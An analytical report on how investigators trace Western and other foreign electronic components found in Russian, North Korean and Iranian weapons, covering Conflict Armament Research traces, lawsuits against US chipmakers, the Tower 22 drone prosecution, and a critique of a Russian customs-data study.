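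CAR concluded that North Korea had made the missile. It was probably a KN-23 or a KN-24, two short-range models that North Korea first tested in 2019, but too little of it survived to show which.

The number 112 could stand for the February 11 plant, which reportedly assembles these missiles, or for 2023 in North Korea's Juche calendar, which counts years from 1912. A missile used on 18 August 2024 had actuators marked 113, which suggests the number is a year, since a plant's name would not change annually. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024) interprets 113 as 2024. If so, the missile was less than eight months old when it struck.

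UN sanctions monitors also identified the Kharkiv missile as North Korean, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *UN experts say debris from North Korean missile found in Ukraine* (2024). They could not independently verify who launched it and cited Ukrainian trajectory data indicating a launch from inside Russia. Ukraine is a party to the war, but Russia still seems the only likely launcher.

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) documented the missile's electronics, mostly from the navigation system, in late January and on 1 February. Its report *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) lists more than 290 components of 50 models, bearing the marks of 26 companies, all of them foreign. About half the components had readable date codes, and more than three-quarters of those codes (roughly 110) were from 2021 to 2023. The newest parts showed that North Korea could not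 have assembled the missile before March 2023. North Korea was therefore still buying chips in recent years, and it must have sent the missile to Russia after the full-scale invasion began.

### Two parts from one European company

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) published these findings before it had sent any trace requests about the missile, and warned that the replies might change them. It also withheld the companies' names because it was working with them to find out who had diverted the parts. CAR is a private organisation and can't force manufacturers to answer, so discretion is presumably part of what it offers in return for their cooperation. But this means outsiders can't check the results with the companies.

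CAR and Hayes published a map of the trade based on one trace. It covers two parts from the navigation systems of North Korean missiles that CAR documented in March and September 2024, not from the missile that hit Kharkiv in January. An EU-based company, labelled "European company A" on the map, made both parts.

| Stage | Older part | Newer part |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture in a European company's name | November 2017 | March 2021 |
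| Shipment to a Hong Kong distributor | December 2017 | April 2021 |
| Last known holders | Wholesalers in China | Wholesalers in China |
| Sale to North Korea | No record | No record |
| Weapon | KN-23 or KN-24 | KN-23 or KN-24 |

The European company legally exported the parts to Hong Kong in several shipments. The older part left Europe before North Korea had tested this type of missile, so either the buyer wanted it for something else or it spent some time in storage.

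The map continues to the February 11 factory, but the sales records end with the wholesalers. Investigators know the parts reached the factory only because they found them in the missiles. They don't know who made the last sale, when it happened or how the parts crossed the border.

Even the wholesalers' names are less certain than the shipment to Hong Kong. The European company knows where it sent its goods, but the wholesalers are only the "reported customers", and a distributor that wanted to hide a sale could name a false customer.

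CAR identified three of these customers for the part documented in March and calls them Wholesalers A, B and C. Wholesaler A had taken part in trade shows between China and North Korea since at least 2009, and former North Korean leader Kim Jong-il had reportedly visited it in the mid-2000s. Wholesaler B was also a customer for the components documented in September.

Wholesaler A's history makes it a plausible supplier, but a visit from Kim Jong-il about ten years before the older part was made is weak evidence that it sold that part. Wholesaler B seems the better lead because the evidence against it concerns the components themselves. B could still be innocent, since a wholesaler that bought heavily from the Hong Kong distributor would probably appear in both traces.

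The map labels all three wholesalers as "listed end user". That should have worried anyone who saw the paperwork, because a wholesaler buys goods to resell them.

### Why several answers are better than one

Wholesaler B stands out because it appears in two traces. CAR used the same reasoning when it compared the replies to its at least 1,500 trace requests and repeatedly found the same few large distributors.

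A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose a missile contains a processor, an amplifier and a memory chip from three manufacturers. Fifty distributors trade in such parts, and each production batch goes to five of them. The manufacturers look up the lot codes and reply:

| Part | Distributors that received the batch |
|---|---|
| Processor | A, B, C, D, E |
| Amplifier | B, F, G, H, J |
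| Memory chip | B, K, L, M, N |

The first reply leaves five possible suppliers and no reason to prefer any of them. The second is weak evidence for distributor B, because two random lists of five names out of fifty share at least one name about 42% of the time. Three random lists all share a name only about 5% of the time, so after the third reply it is fairly likely that the missile maker gets its parts through B.

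This calculation assumes that all fifty distributors are the same size. If B handles 80% of all batches, it will appear on all three lists about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) even if none of its chips went to the missile maker. With ten lists, the chance falls to about 11%. Investigators therefore need many more replies to draw conclusions about a large distributor than a small one, which is a good reason to send 1,500 requests.

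The missile maker may also use several suppliers, in which case none will appear on every list. Investigators then have to look for a distributor that appears more often than its market share would predict.

CAR and Hayes do not give market shares for the distributors they found. These are large companies, so they would probably also appear often if someone traced the chips in washing machines. The finding is therefore better evidence of where checks could stop the most diversion than of which distributors knowingly took part in it. CAR describes such companies as choke points.

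The two North Korean parts are a weak example of this convergence. Both came from the same manufacturer, which may have used one distributor for all its Hong Kong sales. A match between parts from unrelated manufacturers would be more informative. So would a second trace from another country's weapons, like the one that connected a Japanese part in a Shahed with drones used against Saudi Arabia.

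Some intermediaries belong to the state that wants the parts. Glocom presented itself as a Malaysian company but was a front for Pan Systems Pyongyang, a North Korean firm that raised money for the country's main intelligence agency, according to the UN Panel of Experts. But CAR and Hayes found that most intermediaries in their investigations had no direct links with the Russian, Iranian or North Korean authorities. They were distributors and online retailers trying to make a profit. Governments might change the behaviour of such companies with fines or the threat of losing suppliers, but these measures would do little to deter a front company.

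### What manufacturers can be expected to know

The EU company whose signal relay turned up in another North Korean missile gave CAR the usual defence that it could not trace resales. The relay has many uses and no serial number, which is common for cheap electronics. But a manufacturer chooses its distributors and can require them by contract to report their customers. It has less influence over the traders who buy from those customers.

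The defence is fairly convincing for European company A. CAR did not document a North Korean ballistic missile until 2024, years after both shipments, so the company could not have learned of the risk from recovered parts. It might have discovered Wholesaler A's connection with North Korea if it had known the wholesaler's name at the time and looked beyond sanctions lists. It is debatable whether a company should be expected to do that for a batch of inexpensive parts.

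Hayes points out that thorough checks are unattractive to companies that sell small quantities of cheap components to many buyers. He adds that the original manufacturer often knows enough to recognise a suspicious order, but the order usually goes to a distributor that lacks that knowledge.

He gives the example of PL9009, a British control on aircraft parts that applies only to Iran. Many British companies that don't trade with Iran legally treat these parts as uncontrolled, because recording their status costs money and brings no benefit. The next buyer may then never learn that the parts are controlled, and can plausibly claim ignorance after reselling them to Iran. PL9009 covers avionics and engines but not the general-purpose chips in most traces, which may have no such status to pass on.

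Hayes also criticises how the British authorities use the Common High Priority List. The authorities ask exporters to prove that they made proper checks, under threat of prosecution, although the list is only a warning and most exporters are trying to comply. He would prefer a new licensing rule covering any item, listed or not, that the exporter knows or has reason to suspect is meant for a forbidden use. Companies would then have a clearer idea of what the law requires. He acknowledges that the rule would not cover parts made outside the participating countries.

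### The case for more corporate responsibility

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held a hearing on American technology in Russian weapons on 27 February 2024. The witnesses included people from RUSI and CAR. In her testimony, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine*, Ribakova (2024) argued that manufacturers had to take more responsibility, starting with "the initial sale of an item to a distributor".

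Ribakova, of the Kyiv School of Economics, based this partly on the number of transactions. Russia imported high-priority goods in more than 800,000 transactions between January and October 2023, far more than the authorities could investigate. She compared the problem with money laundering, where governments rely on banks to find and block suspicious customers.

The comparison is imperfect because a bank normally knows who sends a payment through it and where the money goes next, while a chipmaker may know only the first of five buyers. Ribakova partly addresses this by proposing that banks also help trace the trade in controlled goods. Even when a resale creates no customs declaration, the buyer probably pays by bank transfer.

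Texas Instruments' lawyer Shannon Thompson told Congress the same year that shipments of its chips to Russia were illicit and unauthorised, according to Briefly's news summary *Intel and AMD sued for chips in Russian missiles*. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Ribakova's argument, because a company can forbid resale and still be careless about a distributor that is likely to resell anyway.

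Ribakova thought companies would improve their checks only if governments imposed "meaningful fines" for violations. The US Commerce Department has fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia since January 2025, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). That averages less than $1 million per firm, which is unlikely to deter a large chipmaker. The total may be low partly because violations are hard to prove when the first sale was legal.

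### The Texas lawsuits

On 10 December 2025, lawyers for dozens of Ukrainian civilians filed five lawsuits in a Texas state court against Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics. Euromaidan Press' *Merchants of death* (2025) reports that an Iskander missile killed one of the victims, three-year-old Tymofii, while he was playing on a swing. The suits concern five attacks between 2023 and 2025, according to Briefly. One involved Iranian drones with Intel and AMD components, and the others involved Kh-101 and Iskander missiles.

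The plaintiffs allege that the companies sold to third parties that they knew, or should have known, were supplying Russia, as Curriden (2025) reports in *Lawsuits*. The plaintiffs do not need to show that the companies sold directly to Russia. According to EMSNow's *Ukrainians sue US chip firms for powering Russian drones, missiles*, they accuse the chipmakers of ignoring years of press reports, government warnings and shareholder pressure. The companies have said that they comply fully with sanctions and stopped their business in Russia when the war broke out.

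The defendants had the cases moved to a federal court, which combined them. The plaintiffs at first opposed the move but accepted it in February. *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court* (Curriden, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer, Mikal Watts, said they had learned that the US government had told Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD that their practices did not follow export-control law. Watts would not discuss the new evidence. If he is right, the companies would find it much harder to argue that they had no warning.

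Both sides argued over the companies' request for dismissal on 19 May 2026. Curriden (2026), in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*, describes the main disputes:

| Issue | Companies | Plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Finding a chip in a missile does not prove misconduct by its maker | The companies failed to take ordinary care over dangerous goods |
| Warning signs | They sold lawful products and do not know how Russia got them | Export law required them to know their customers and look for red flags |
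| Jurisdiction | Only federal law can regulate exports | The case does not affect foreign policy |
| Time limit | The plaintiffs missed a two-year deadline | War suspends the deadline |

Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked how a court could know what ordinary care was. Robert Julian, for the plaintiffs, answered, "Expert testimony and common sense." The question is difficult because there is no generally accepted standard for how many sales a chipmaker should follow. The standard would presumably also depend on the date, since a chipmaker that sold to a doubtful distributor in 2023 had much public reporting to warn it, but one whose chip left the factory in 2017 did not.

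The judge dismissed the case on 1 July, as Curriden (2026) reports in *Judge*. He rejected the argument that federal law ruled out the claims, but found that the plaintiffs had not shown how the companies' conduct caused their injuries. To do so, they had to show that it was "a substantial factor" without which the harm would not have occurred. He ruled on what the plaintiffs had alleged, so he did not decide whether the companies had been careless. Plaintiffs in this position can appeal, and courts often let them file an improved complaint.

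Better tracing could fill part of the gap. Ideally, the plaintiffs would have a chip from the missile that injured them, its lot code, and a sales record tracing it to a distributor the company had reason to distrust. Debris from another missile of the same type is much less useful. Curriden describes the plaintiffs as victims of an attack on a large children's hospital, presumably Okhmatdyt in Kyiv. Many reports attributed Western parts to the missile that hit Okhmatdyt, but those parts came from a different Kh-101.

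Even a complete trace might not be enough to blame one company for a particular attack, because Russia has a large choice of suppliers. If Texas Instruments had dropped a suspicious distributor, Russia might have bought the same chip elsewhere or used a competitor's. That is a good argument for stricter controls, but the plaintiffs would have a better case if they could show that Russia had no adequate substitute for the part. The return of American processors to the Kinzhal's on-board computer suggests that some parts have no adequate substitute.

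The plaintiffs also have trouble getting evidence. CAR depends on voluntary replies, whereas a court can order companies to hand over their sales records. But plaintiffs often get few of those records until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss, and these plaintiffs might have needed the records to survive it. Future lawsuits could also make manufacturers more reluctant to answer trace requests, if they expect their replies to end up in court.

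Another group of Ukrainian civilians and bereaved families sued the American networking company Ubiquiti in a federal court in Manhattan in August 2026. They allege that its long-range wireless equipment was an important part of Russia's drone campaign, according to TechRadar's *Ubiquiti sued by Ukrainian families*. *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War*, by the American law firm Littler, suggests that more such cases may follow. Finished network equipment may be easier to trace than a chip, because each unit usually has its own serial number, but the plaintiffs will probably still have to link Ubiquiti's conduct to particular attacks.

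## The Tower 22 attack: from a drone's firmware to a criminal trial

Shortly after 5 a.m. on 28 January 2024, an Iranian-made drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a US military outpost in Jordan near the Syrian border. It killed three American soldiers and injured more than 40 others. The White House blamed the Islamic Resistance in Iraq, a coalition of Iran-backed militias, and Iran denied involvement, according to Iran International's *Engineer pleads not guilty in US case of helping Iran's drone program*.

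The FBI recovered the drone, a Shahed-101P, which is smaller than the Shahed-136. In December 2024 US prosecutors charged two engineers. Mohammad Abedini ran an Iranian company that made navigation systems, and Mahdi Sadeghi worked for the American chipmaker Analog Devices. *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Ronald Neal, sets out the evidence against them. The affidavit only had to establish probable cause, the standard for an arrest, so much of it consists of allegations and inferences.

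### The name in the microcontroller

An FBI laboratory extracted data from the microcontroller in the drone's navigation unit. The data listed the manufacturer as SADRA CO. LTD, the device as "SPHR" and the firmware (the stored program that runs the device) as Sepehr version 1.43.023. SADRA is another name for San'at Danesh Rahpooyan Aflak (SDRA), which Abedini co-founded in Tehran in 2011. Sepehr is SDRA's navigation system.

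A microcontroller's brand identifies only its designer, but its firmware can identify a company much closer to the finished weapon. General-purpose microcontrollers usually leave the factory without a program, and the company that builds the navigation unit loads its own. The investigators of the Orlan-10 needed bank records and company filings to find the drone maker's supplier, whereas the name of this navigation unit's supplier was in the wreckage.

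However, firmware is easy to copy. A rival that cloned SDRA's board and loaded its program would also have copied the company name, device label and version number, so those three matches count as one piece of evidence. The circuit board is a second, because it resembled boards in photographs that investigators found in Abedini's email. One of his accounts also contained firmware relating to the same version. SDRA's financial records show that about 99% of its Sepehr sales went to the Aerospace Force of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the main operator of Iran's drones. By far the simplest explanation is that SDRA made the unit.

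The firmware can't show who launched the drone or who sold SDRA the microcontroller. Neal reports that the chip dated from 2022 and shipped in March of that year, so SDRA must have programmed it later. He doesn't name the buyer. He also doesn't say whether the drone led the FBI to SDRA or agents were already investigating the company.

This method won't work on every wreck, because the chip's memory may not survive the explosion, and many microcontrollers let the manufacturer block others from reading the program.

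Reading the memory of more navigation units could help settle whether Russia has used SDRA's products. Esau (2025), in *U.S. Disrupts Iranian Procurement Scheme Tied to Drone Attacks*, considers this likely because Sepehr sales rose sharply after Iran began supplying Russia with drones in 2022. Sales rose from about 52 billion rials in the 2021 fiscal year to 292 billion the next year, an increase of 456%, not the 556% stated in the affidavit. Iranian inflation of more than 40% a year accounts for some of the increase. The affidavit also converts the later figure to $7 million, which is too high for most purposes because it uses a rate close to Iran's official one, and the rial was worth far less on the open market. The timing fits Esau's suggestion, but finding SDRA's name in the memory of a Shahed recovered in Ukraine would be much better evidence.

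### Sensors from Massachusetts

A drone's navigation system uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, to estimate the drone's position when it has no satellite signal. Many of these sensors are microelectromechanical systems (MEMS), chips with microscopic moving parts, and may be only a few millimetres across when packaged. Fitness trackers use similar sensors, but exporting the types used in aircraft navigation to Iran requires a US licence.

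The affidavit refers to the sensor manufacturer only as "U.S. Company 1". Analog Devices has confirmed that it employed Sadeghi and dismissed him after his arrest, according to Perkins Coie's *Trade secrets*.

Abedini had known about the restrictions for years. Around 2014, as a doctoral student in Tehran, he asked Analog Devices for sensors, and the company refused because of US sanctions. By January 2016 he was a researcher in Lausanne, Switzerland, and the company shipped parts to his university address. The invoice named the recipient as "SDRA, Mohammad Abedini".

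Abedini then emailed officials at Geneva airport to ask whether he could take the parts to Tehran in his luggage. He described them as unrestricted parts that students typically used in projects, although many were on the US control list. The officials told him he could take them in his hand luggage, and he travelled to Iran that May.

Sadeghi's connection with SDRA also began before he joined Analog Devices. He had co-founded a fitness-sensor company in Massachusetts, and in 2016 he sought money from an Iranian government foundation for a sister company in Iran. That sister company agreed to buy $250,000 of prototypes from SDRA. One of his business partners joked in emails about going to jail over the plan, which suggests the founders knew it was legally risky, though Sadeghi didn't write the jokes.

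In December 2016 Sadeghi ordered American electronics, at least some of them export-controlled, and gave SDRA as the customer reference for two items. He flew to Iran on 2 January. A year later he emailed Abedini the contact details of an Analog Devices distributor in Hong Kong.

In 2019 Abedini co-founded the company Illumove in Lausanne, and Sadeghi went to work for Analog Devices. That August Sadeghi recommended Illumove to a colleague and wrote that he had worked closely with its team. Abedini had registered the company's web domain ten days earlier. In 2021 Analog Devices hired Illumove to develop an evaluation board, a circuit board on which customers can try out sensors. From May 2022 Analog Devices sent at least ten shipments of components to Switzerland for Abedini. It also shared technical datasheets, many of them unpublished, at least 14 times while he was apparently in Iran.

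Neal calls Illumove a front for SDRA. The best evidence is a draft agreement that describes Illumove as SDRA's sales and branding arm and says that Abedini would hold the shares because of sanctions on Iran. An SDRA executive also wrote in 2021 that any work for Illumove should count as work for SDRA. Sadeghi's lawyers later argued that Illumove was a genuine company that worked on motion tracking. It could have been both a front and a genuine company, since it did real work for Analog Devices, apparently with SDRA's staff.

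It is less clear how much this route contributed to the drones. Illumove obtained the same types of sensor that SDRA used in the Sepehr, but no published lot code or serial number connects any of them to Tower 22. The shipments were worth tens of thousands of dollars in total and included evaluation boards, which are more useful for designing a product than for mass-producing it. SDRA may have bought most of its production parts elsewhere. It also hoped to make its own sensors, and the unpublished datasheets may have been more useful for that than the parts.

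### Why customs data would have missed the route

An export declaration for a shipment to Illumove would have shown an American company sending a few sensors to a customer in Switzerland. If Abedini then took them to Tehran in a bag, there would probably be no declaration for that leg. The datasheets went by email and never passed through customs. The Orlan-10's importer was visible in trade records because it bought millions of dollars' worth of parts in its own name, whereas Illumove's deliveries went to a university address.

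The FBI instead used search warrants for email accounts, along with travel, financial and internet records. These cover some parts of the route better than others:

| Alleged step | Main evidence | What the FBI had to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Parts reached Abedini in Switzerland | Invoices and emails about shipments | Very little |
| Parts went on to Iran | Travel dates, airport email, forwarded parts list | That he carried them |
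| Datasheets reached SDRA | Emails forwarded to its staff | Very little |
| SDRA staff joined Illumove's online meetings | Similar names, purchases of software that hides a user's location | Who the participants were |
| Sadeghi knew SDRA's business | His company's contract, logins from SDRA's internet address | How much he knew |

The strongest evidence that parts went on to Iran comes from one trip in 2023. On 18 April Analog Devices told Abedini that it had shipped about $15,000 worth of parts to Switzerland. He arrived there from Tehran on 5 May, flew back on 18 May, and forwarded the list of parts to an SDRA employee the same day. This sequence is hard to explain innocently, but nobody reports having seen the parts in his luggage. Esau states as fact that both men smuggled sensors in their suitcases, but the FBI only inferred this.

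Analog Devices could have spotted some of the warning signs without a search warrant. Esau points to Sadeghi's frequent trips to Iran, Abedini's years lecturing at an EU-sanctioned Iranian university, and an SDRA logo in Illumove's project proposal. Trips to Iran are a weak reason to suspect an engineer who was born there. The logo is stronger evidence, and the company's own records may have been stronger still, because it had refused to supply Abedini in Iran and later addressed an invoice to him at SDRA. Searching for his name among past customers might have revealed the connection before the company signed a contract with Illumove.

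### Charges, sanctions and a verdict

The amount of evidence needed depends on how it will be used. A research group can publish a probable connection if it explains its doubts. A government can freeze a company's assets on less evidence than it needs to imprison someone.

| Use of the evidence | Who decides | Test | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published report | Author or editor | No fixed legal test | Several accounts linking the drone to SDRA |
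| Criminal complaint | Judge | Probable cause | Charges against both men |
| Sanctions listing | Government agency | Legal criteria for listing | Sanctions on Abedini, a colleague and two companies |
| Conviction | Jury | Beyond reasonable doubt | Sadeghi guilty on three of five counts |

The US Treasury sanctioned SDRA, Illumove, Abedini and SDRA's chief technology officer, Kaveh Merat, on 18 December 2024, two days after the arrests. It used an executive order against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to Willkie's *United States targets individuals and entities that helped Iran* (2024). The State Department listed another Iranian under the same order that day. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) shows how broad the criteria can be, covering activities that have contributed materially to the spread of such weapons or their delivery systems, or that "pose a risk"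 of doing so.

Under that test, an agency doesn't have to match a part to a particular weapon. The listing froze any assets the four had in the United States and generally banned Americans from dealing with them. It also let the government act against Merat and the two companies, none of whom were charged in the indictment. Sadeghi was not on the list.

The indictment charged both men with breaking the sanctions on Iran, but only Abedini with supporting a terrorist organisation and thereby causing the soldiers' deaths, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Iranian Man Indicted for Providing Material Support to Foreign Terrorist Organization* (2024). Italian police had arrested him in Milan at the request of the United States, which wanted him extradited.

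Italy released Abedini on 12 January 2025. Its justice ministry said that breaking the American sanctions law was not a crime in Italy, which the extradition treaty required it to be, and that nothing so far supported the terrorism charges, according to ANSA's *Nordio asks to revoke Abedini's arrest* (2025). The ministry said the evidence clearly showed only that he made and traded technology with "potential, though not exclusive, military applications" (LaPresse, 2025).

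The first reason is a point of law that better evidence could not have changed. The second is hard to reconcile with the FBI's account of SDRA's sales to the IRGC, though the ministry was judging only the documents it had at the time. Politics may also have affected the decision. Iran detained the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala three days after Abedini's arrest, and she returned home four days before his release, though Tehran denied any connection. His release is therefore poor evidence that the American case was weak.

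Sadeghi therefore went on trial alone in Boston in June 2026. He had been in custody for about 18 months when Judge Indira Talwani granted him bail, according to Raymond (2026, *Iran-born engineer wins bail ahead of U.S. trial tied to deadly*). None of the charges against him concerned the attack, and Talwani barred evidence about it to avoid "unfair prejudice", Raymond reports (2026, *Iranian-born engineer convicted in US of exporting technology to Iran*).

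The jury had to decide whether Sadeghi had knowingly helped send technology to Iran. The deaths of three soldiers could have influenced jurors without helping them answer that question. Prosecutors had acknowledged in February that they had no evidence Sadeghi knew of any link between the technology and the drone, according to ABC News' *US citizen is found guilty of helping export tech to Iran* (2026). They could describe Abedini's company and the possible military uses of its products to the jury only in general terms.

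Sadeghi's lawyer argued that he had only advised an old friend on doing business with Analog Devices, that he had nothing to gain, and that there was no proof the parts had reached Iran. On 13 July the jury convicted him of conspiracy and two sanctions violations, and acquitted him of two others. American rules also forbid sending goods to a third country knowing that they are meant for Iran, so prosecutors may not have had to prove that any particular sensor reached Iran.

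The conviction makes the procurement case against Sadeghi much stronger than it was in the affidavit, but it doesn't establish that he supplied any part of the Tower 22 drone. This is easy to miss in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Convicted of Violating U.S. Sanctions Against Iran*, which describes the attack and the drone's navigation system alongside the verdict.

Talwani set sentencing for 13 October 2026, but the outcome does not appear to have been reported by early December. Each of the three counts carries up to 20 years in prison, though the maximum is a poor guide to the likely sentence. Igor Kazhdan, who sold electronics to the Orlan-10's importer, faced up to 40 years and received probation.

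No jury has considered the firmware. It matters most to the charges against Abedini, who is believed to be in Iran and whom the United States still lists as a fugitive. He is presumed innocent unless convicted. On the most serious charges, prosecutors would have to prove that he knowingly supported the IRGC and that this support resulted in the three deaths. SDRA's sales records could help them prove that he knowingly supported the IRGC, and the firmware could help them link that support to the deaths.

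## Russian customs records for 2023: who made, sold and shipped the parts

The cases so far concern particular companies. To measure the whole trade, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, used Russian customs records for January to October 2023. They found that Russia had imported $8.77 billion of goods on the Common High Priority List, and $22.23 billion of goods on a wider list of their own.

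The KSE Institute and an international working group on sanctions produced the study. The group is known as Yermak-McFaul after Andriy Yermak, who then ran the Ukrainian president's office, and Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow. It consults the Ukrainian government and wants stricter controls, and Vladyslav Vlasiuk, who co-wrote the study, is now Ukraine's sanctions commissioner. That is a reason to check the conclusions carefully, and the study includes enough figures to do so.

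### From parts to customs codes

The researchers started with Ukraine's public database of foreign parts, which then held 2,797 components. Companies from the sanctions coalition had made 95% of them, and American companies alone had made 72%. The American chipmakers Analog Devices and Texas Instruments had made 14% and 13% respectively.

Those shares depend on which wrecks Ukrainian laboratories had examined, and a rare missile can add as many entries as a type of drone that Russia launches every night. So the database is a good guide to the kinds of parts Russia uses but a poor guide to quantities.

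The researchers searched customs data for such parts using HS codes from the Common High Priority List, which then had 45 six-digit codes. They called the goods under these codes "battlefield goods". They also drew up a list of 485 more detailed Russian codes for what they called "critical components". The wreckage influenced the choice of codes, but the researchers did not work out a code for each of the 2,797 components, and no calculation connects particular parts to the dollar totals.

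Choosing a code also takes some judgement. A voltage converter might fall under 8504.40, for static converters, or under 8542.39 if it is a single chip. Both codes are on the list, so confusing them would do little harm, but an importer who wants to hide a part can declare it under a code that isn't on the list.

The researchers then extracted the Russian import declarations under these codes. More than 800,000 declarations covered battlefield goods alone, with an average value of at most $11,000. The dataset omits some trade within the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs-free bloc that includes Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Armenia and Belarus, so the totals probably understate imports through those countries.

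Finally, they identified the company behind each good and the country of its headquarters. They could not do this for 8% of the battlefield goods by value, or for about a fifth of the critical components. They would also have counted a counterfeit Texas Instruments chip as American.

The main error, much larger than these, arises because a single code covers both military and civilian goods. Code 8517.62 includes equipment that sends and routes data, from radio modules to home Wi-Fi routers. The Chinese router maker TP-Link and the Chinese camera maker Hikvision are among the 15 largest sellers of battlefield goods to Russia, and companies with the same names are among the 15 largest Russian buyers. Most of that trade was presumably in ordinary routers and security cameras.

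The wider list contains even more civilian trade. Its largest category is car parts and equipment, worth $5.63 billion, or a quarter of the total. The biggest seller was the Chinese carmaker Great Wall Motor, and the second-biggest buyer was Havejl Motor, presumably the Russian arm of Great Wall's Haval brand.

The arms trade is easier to judge from the study's separate figures for more than 250 companies whose products had repeatedly turned up in Russian weapons. Their products accounted for about $2.9 billion, or 13%, of the critical components, and about half of that was semiconductors. That sum probably still includes many office computers and printers, since Hewlett Packard is one of the larger suppliers.

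The study found that Russian firms with known links to the arms industry bought at least 18% of the imported Analog Devices products and at least 16% of those from Texas Instruments. The military shares could be higher, because a trading house can supply a missile factory without any visible connection to it. For Analog Devices, the share could be anywhere from 18% to nearly all, and customs records alone can't narrow that range.

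### How wreckage shaped the priority list

The Common High Priority List grew out of evidence from recovered weapons. When laboratories kept finding ceramic capacitors in missiles, for example, governments could look up the customs code for them and ask exporters to watch goods under that code. An early EU version had 38 codes and gave the Kalibr and Kh-101 missiles, the Orlan-10 drone and the Ka-52 helicopter as examples of weapons that used the goods.

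The list changed quickly. In May 2023 the US Commerce Department and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, gave banks and others nine codes to watch, according to S&P Global's *U.S. FinCEN & BIS High Priority Items List* (2023). Britain published its first version on 30 May, in *Russia sanctions common high priority items list* (2023). The coalition's list had 45 codes by September, and BIS's February 2024 version had 50.

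The UK government's *Update to the Common High Priority List* explains that the list covers both electronics recovered from wrecked weapons and the equipment for making and testing them. The last five codes added are for computer-controlled machine tools, which don't turn up in the wreckage, so officials had to work backwards from the parts to the machines that made them.

Customs codes are easy to get wrong, and the British government had to correct one in its published list. Bilousova and colleagues give the code for printed circuits as 8434.00 in one appendix, but the right code is 8534.00, and heading 8434 is for milking machines. Their more detailed list has the right code, so this is probably a typing error. An exporter who copied the wrong code into a screening system would flag milking machines instead of printed circuits.

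Conflict Armament Research (CAR) tested the finished list against parts it had documented in three weapons: the Kh-69 cruise missile, the North Korean KN-23 or KN-24 ballistic missile, and Shahed-136-type drones. CAR and Hayes report that less than 10% of the parts were not on the list. About 40% of the Kh-69 parts and more than 25% of the drone parts were in Tier 1, the most critical group.

The chart that accompanies these figures has separate categories for parts outside the list and parts that CAR could not identify, so the figure of less than 10% does not mean that more than 90% were on the list. The chart also shows some parts from each weapon in Tier 4A, which is mostly for production and testing equipment. These were presumably printed circuits, which belong to the same tier.

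The test was at least partly independent of the evidence behind the list, because CAR first documented a North Korean missile in January 2024 and a Kh-69 that June, when the list was nearly or entirely complete. The test is good evidence that the list misses few weapon parts, but it can't show how well the list separates them from other parts. The four codes in Tier 1 cover practically every finished integrated circuit, so many of the parts on a washing machine's control board would probably be on the list too.

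Such tests also cannot detect the bias that arises because investigators learn which components matter from weapons that Russia managed to build. If controls had cut off a component completely, it would gradually disappear from new wrecks, so a list based on wreckage would tend to contain the components that Russia could still get.

### How far imports had fallen

The study's best-known finding is that imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were only 10% below their pre-sanctions level. That figure is inconsistent with the ten-month total of $8.77 billion, which averages $877 million a month. The researchers used a monthly average of $932 million to calculate the 10% fall.

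The 10% fall appears to describe the study's whole "rebound phase", which seems to have begun in August 2022, rather than January to October 2023 alone. The study's chart gives the same average, rounded to $0.93 billion, for that phase. Russia imported $1.04 billion of battlefield goods a month between August and December 2022, and averaging those five months with the ten from 2023 gives $931 million. The same calculation reproduces the study's average for critical components. For January to October 2023 alone, the fall was about 15% for battlefield goods and 31% for critical components, compared with the 10% and 29% in the text.

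The choice of starting point matters even more. According to Bilousova and colleagues, imports were unusually high in the last three months of 2021, at $1.59 billion a month, because Russia was preparing for war. Those months raise the pre-sanctions average.

| Comparison period | Battlefield goods per month | January–October 2023 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021–February 2022 | $1.04 billion | 15% lower |
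| The same, without October–December 2021 | $0.89 billion | 1% lower |
| March–July 2022 | $0.57 billion | 55% higher |

Compared with prewar months, excluding the stockpiling months, the dollar value of this trade had almost completely recovered, though critical components were still about 24% lower. Higher prices account for some of the recovery, so Russia was probably getting fewer goods for its money.

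### Four answers to where a part came from

A Russian import declaration can help identify where a good's maker has its headquarters, where the good was made, where its seller is based, and which country it was shipped to Russia from. Bilousova and colleagues determined each of these separately and distinguished Hong Kong from mainland China.

| Question | Coalition | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Coalition, wider list |
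|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's home country | 43.9% | 41.0% | 2.1% | 32.8% |
| Place of production | 20.9% | 63.1% | 1.1% | 27.2% |
| Seller's country | 9.7% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 13.8% |
| Country of dispatch | 4.8% | 53.2% | 22.7% | 12.9% |

The first three percentage columns cover battlefield goods. For sellers on the wider list, the study's text gives the coalition's share as 11.8%, but the slices in its chart add up to 13.8%.

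Controls had stopped most of the coalition's direct sales and shipments to Russia, but goods with coalition brands still arrived through other countries. The first and last rows are therefore both correct, even though the coalition looks like Russia's largest supplier in the first and seems to have nearly stopped supplying it in the last.

The table also gives a minimum for transshipment. Factories in coalition countries made 20.9% of the battlefield goods, but only 4.8% of the goods were shipped to Russia from a coalition country. If the declarations give the true place of production, at least 16.1%, or about $1.4 billion, must have been made in the coalition and shipped from somewhere else. Some of these goods may have been old stock that was already abroad.

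Machine tools show this particularly clearly. The study followed computer-controlled machines and spare parts from 38 manufacturers that a Ukrainian research group considered especially important to Russia. Imports came to $292 million in the ten months. The coalition's shares were:

| Question | Coalition share |
|---|---|
| Maker's home country | 97.8% |
| Place of production | 76.7% |
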